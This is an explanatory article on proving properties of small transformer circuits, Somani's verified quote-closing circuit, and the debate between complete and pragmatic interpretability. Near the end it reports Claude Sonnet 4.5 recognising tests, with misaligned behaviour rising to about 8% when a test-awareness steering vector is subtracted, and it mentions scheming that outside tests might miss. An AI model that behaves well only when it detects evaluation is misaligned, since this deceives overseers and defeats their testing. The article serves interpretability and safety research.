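
When a model is small enough, a solver can check its circuits directly. Somani did this for two circuits in a model with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One circuit closes quotation marks, and the other chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. The solver verified each circuit on all 128 inputs for its task.

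In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the extracted circuits were too complex to encode, and most of the small ones also failed on new prompts. Somani chose each circuit using one set of prompts, then tested it once on new prompts. After each round, Somani added the test prompts to the set used to choose the next circuit.

| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuit | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
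|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to choose it, but wrong on nine new ones. The final bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 edges and used all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly isolated anything. The final quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt.

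A single failure refutes a claim about every prompt, so 255 correct answers out of 256 is not enough, though it would be excellent for most purposes. Both tasks need the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference in circuit size to how the two behaviours are distributed across the model's components, not to task difficulty.

After round C, Somani stopped looking for a circuit that would work on new prompts. Somani declared the 1,280 prompts from that round to be the domain and set out to build a quote-closing circuit that was right on all of them. Because Somani used the whole domain to build the circuit, the result provides no evidence about other prompts.

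### Removing LayerNorm and installing programs

Somani began with a model that avoided two operations that are hard to verify. It used LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines, instead of GPT-2's smooth activation function, and sparsemax instead of softmax. Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores into attention weights that add up to 1, but it is made of linear pieces and sets many weights to exactly zero.

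The next obstacle was LayerNorm, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Somani replaced this standard deviation with a constant at each of the model's 25 LayerNorms in turn, while training the model for another 5,000 steps. This made each LayerNorm linear, so Somani could merge it into the next weight matrix. The loss on web text rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056, an increase of about 0.9% in perplexity.

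Keeping a simplified form of normalisation had worked less well. A piecewise-linear version raised the baseline model's loss from 3.134 to 3.318. In one small model that used it, the proof method could not determine whether the model was robust for half of the inputs, although nobody found a perturbation that changed an answer.

Attention was the last obstacle because a head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Both vectors depend on the input, and linear arithmetic does not allow the product of two unknowns. Somani replaced this scoring in two heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9, with short programs. Each program is a fixed rule based on tokens' identities and positions. For example, it might select the most recent opening quotation mark. The head's remaining matrices still determine what it copies from the selected position. For any given prompt,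 the program's selection is known in advance, so the rest of the head's computation is linear.

### How retraining bypassed the programs

Installing the programs left the full model wrong on 23 of the 1,280 prompts. Somani first tried to fix this by retraining the whole model. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each failed, and a corrected version then reached full accuracy. But Somani could delete both programs from the retrained model without changing its choice of mark on any prompt, so the model did not need the readable mechanism to choose correctly.

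The same thing happened in the model with 8,000 weights. Somani then added a training objective that made the model depend on the programs, but part of the mechanism moved to a later head, which Somani also had to replace with a program.

To test whether retraining had created the bypass in the larger model, Somani ablated the two original heads in the version without programs. The model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%), so a backup route had covered those prompts from the start, and retraining had only dealt with the remaining 24. This backup resembles those that cause some cases of self-repair. Ablating the whole selected circuit left 710 correct answers, not far above the 640 expected from always choosing the same mark.

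### Freezing the rest of the model

Somani then froze every weight outside the two program heads and trained only the matrices through which those heads read and write. Let $\theta$ be the frozen weights, $\phi$ the trainable ones and $\phi_0$ their values before training. Let $M_{-H}$ be the model with the program heads' outputs set to zero. Then

$$M_{-H}(x;\, \theta, \phi) = M_{-H}(x;\, \theta, \phi_0) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

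because $\phi$ can affect the model's output only through the heads that are now off. Anything the trained model can do without the programs, it could already do before training. Training therefore cannot create a new bypass. Unlike Somani's other guarantees, this one covers every possible text, and it needs no solver. Hashes taken before and after training confirm that the other weights did not change.

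With the rest of the model frozen, training brought both the circuit and the full model to 1,280 correct answers. Adjusting only two numbers, the strengths of the program heads' outputs, was enough to reach this score. Training the full matrices gave slightly better perplexity, so Somani kept that version.

The old bypass remained, so the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both programs removed, as the equation requires. In the full model, the programs therefore make a difference on only 24 prompts. Deleting the verified mechanism would not remove the skill, because the model would keep 98% of its accuracy. Somebody who wanted to remove the skill would also have to find and disable the old bypass, and the proof gives no information about where it is.

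Replacing the two heads raised perplexity from 24.67 to 25.57, or about 3.6%, perhaps because the heads also did things the fixed rules can't. The resulting perplexity is about 11% higher than that of the ordinary model Somani trained as a baseline. Somani did not test the final model on a broad set of benchmarks, or measure how much perplexity would rise if someone replaced many mechanisms.

### The verified circuit

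After training, Somani searched for the circuit again and found that it no longer needed the head in layer 9. The three remaining edges formed a single chain from the embeddings to the first MLP block, the program head in layer 7, and finally the logits. The string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model has the same overall structure, with an early MLP block that identifies the quotation mark and a later head that copies its type.

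Somani's first method of writing the circuit as a formula took about 494 seconds for one prompt, so all 1,280 would have taken a week. For a given prompt, however, the program's selection is fixed, and calculating with exact fractions shows whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. A faster method uses this information to reduce the circuit to ordinary arithmetic, which leaves no cases for a solver to search. With this method, checking all four properties on every prompt took 67 seconds.

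Removing any one of the three edges makes the circuit wrong on exactly 640 prompts, which is half of them. This is expected if the edges form a single chain, because a break anywhere stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output, so the circuit gives the same answer every time.

### Deriving the robustness radius

Of the properties that Somani checked, only robustness covers a continuous region, in this case all small disturbances to the circuit's final vector $r$, just before the model converts it into logits. With LayerNorm gone, the logit of token $t$ is

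$$\ell_t(r) = u_t \cdot r + b_t,$$

where $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed. Let $y$ be the correct mark and $t$ the other one. The decision margin $m$ is the correct mark's lead, $\ell_y(r) - \ell_t(r)$. If a disturbance $\eta$ changes each entry of $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin becomes

$$m + (u_y - u_t) \cdot \eta.$$

The worst disturbance moves every entry by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Entry $i$ then lowers it by $\varepsilon\,|u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|$. The correct mark stays ahead under every permitted disturbance exactly when $m$ is greater than the sum of these reductions, so the certified radius is

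$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}.$$

Suppose $r$ has three entries, $u_y - u_t$ is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and the margin is 0.7. The absolute values of the entries of $u_y - u_t$ sum to 3.5, so the radius is $0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2$. A disturbance of that size, $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$, lowers the margin by $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7$, producing a tie.

Across the 1,280 prompts, Somani found radii from 0.0151 to 0.0364, all above the target of 0.01. These figures are exact, whereas bound propagation usually underestimates the radius. But the calculation is easy because only one linear step separates the disturbance from the answer. Since only two tokens are compared, the margin is divided by the same number for every prompt, so the radius is just the margin on a different scale. The radius doesn't cover noise in the embeddings or changes in wording.

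### What is proved, measured and not claimed

The table gives the status of Somani's main claims. The proofs cover the circuit's exact arithmetic, and the measurements come from running the model.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The circuit ranks the correct mark above the other on all 1,280 prompts | Proved |
| Irrelevant differences between these prompts do not change its choice | Proved |
| Each of the three edges is necessary for some of these prompts | Proved |
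| The choice survives disturbances of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final vector | Proved |
| Training the program heads created no new bypass | Proved for every text |
| The full model also chooses the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts | Measured |
| The old bypass covers 1,256 of them | Measured |
| The rebuilt model's perplexity is 25.57 | Measured |
| The original model used this program or this three-edge circuit | Not claimed |
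| The circuit is right on other prompts | Not claimed |
| The correct mark beats every other token in the vocabulary | Not claimed |
| A bracket circuit at this scale has the same properties | Not claimed |

Somani also reports that the solver found a counterexample on a very short synthetic text outside the declared domain, so the guarantee does not extend to all prompts.

A weaker approach leaves the model unchanged. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit from Gao and colleagues' work, then used a solver to check whether a proposed program always agreed with the imitation. A program for counting brackets agreed throughout a small abstract domain. A program for quotation marks matched all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found a three-symbol input for which the program chose the wrong mark. This approach can expose a bad explanation, but a successful proof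 applies only to the imitation, so someone must separately check that the imitation matches the circuit.

### Complete circuits or partial understanding

Rebuilding even this narrow behaviour took considerable work, and researchers disagree about how much effort such detailed understanding deserves. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), partly because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Outside tests may therefore not reveal, for example, whether a model is scheming. Gao compares such tests to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can quickly reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

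Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply when AI systems look very different. If a safety method works for unknown reasons, it may stop working without warning, while people who understand why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. A circuit published in 2022 for identifying indirect objects included more than two dozen whole attention heads and did not explain the MLP blocks. Weight-sparse circuits now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

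Gao does not expect weight-sparse training to reach frontier models, but suggests that a fully understood model at the level of GPT-1 might reveal patterns that help researchers understand GPT-2, and so on. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train special models as a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

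Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once shared the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team now prefers partial understanding that helps with a specific safety problem. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from practical tests, in which autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

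The team also doubts that complete understanding is achievable. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and the team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of an edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made without a circuit or a detailed account of the mechanism. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic made a steering vector from one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

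This is strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but it also illustrates Gao's concern. Some other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without revealing the same misbehaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an edit has suppressed the model's awareness of being tested or caused the new behaviour as a side effect. Knowing the mechanism would help settle this, but nobody can yet describe it completely in a model that large.

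A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could ever answer even one question about a model with certainty, because that would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. The backup route in Somani's model is a small example of such structure. Another commenter argues that simple methods may ultimately achieve less, because training a model against a warning signal tends to hide the signal.

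Neither side wants ambitious work to stop, and Google DeepMind regards it as one bet among several. They mainly disagree about how much effort it deserves and whether to judge it by the rigour of its explanations or by its results on practical tasks. Proving that an edit had removed a skill from a useful model, including any backup routes to that skill, would satisfy both standards.

Newer work may make sparse circuits easier to find. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an existing dense model and approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices with many zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When they replaced one matrix at a time, in models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits typically needed fewer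 connections than those from competing methods. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices together only in GPT-2 small, where they also had to fine-tune the new matrices. Since $AB$ only approximates $W$, applying a proof about one of these circuits to the original model would require another proof that bounds the difference between the two.
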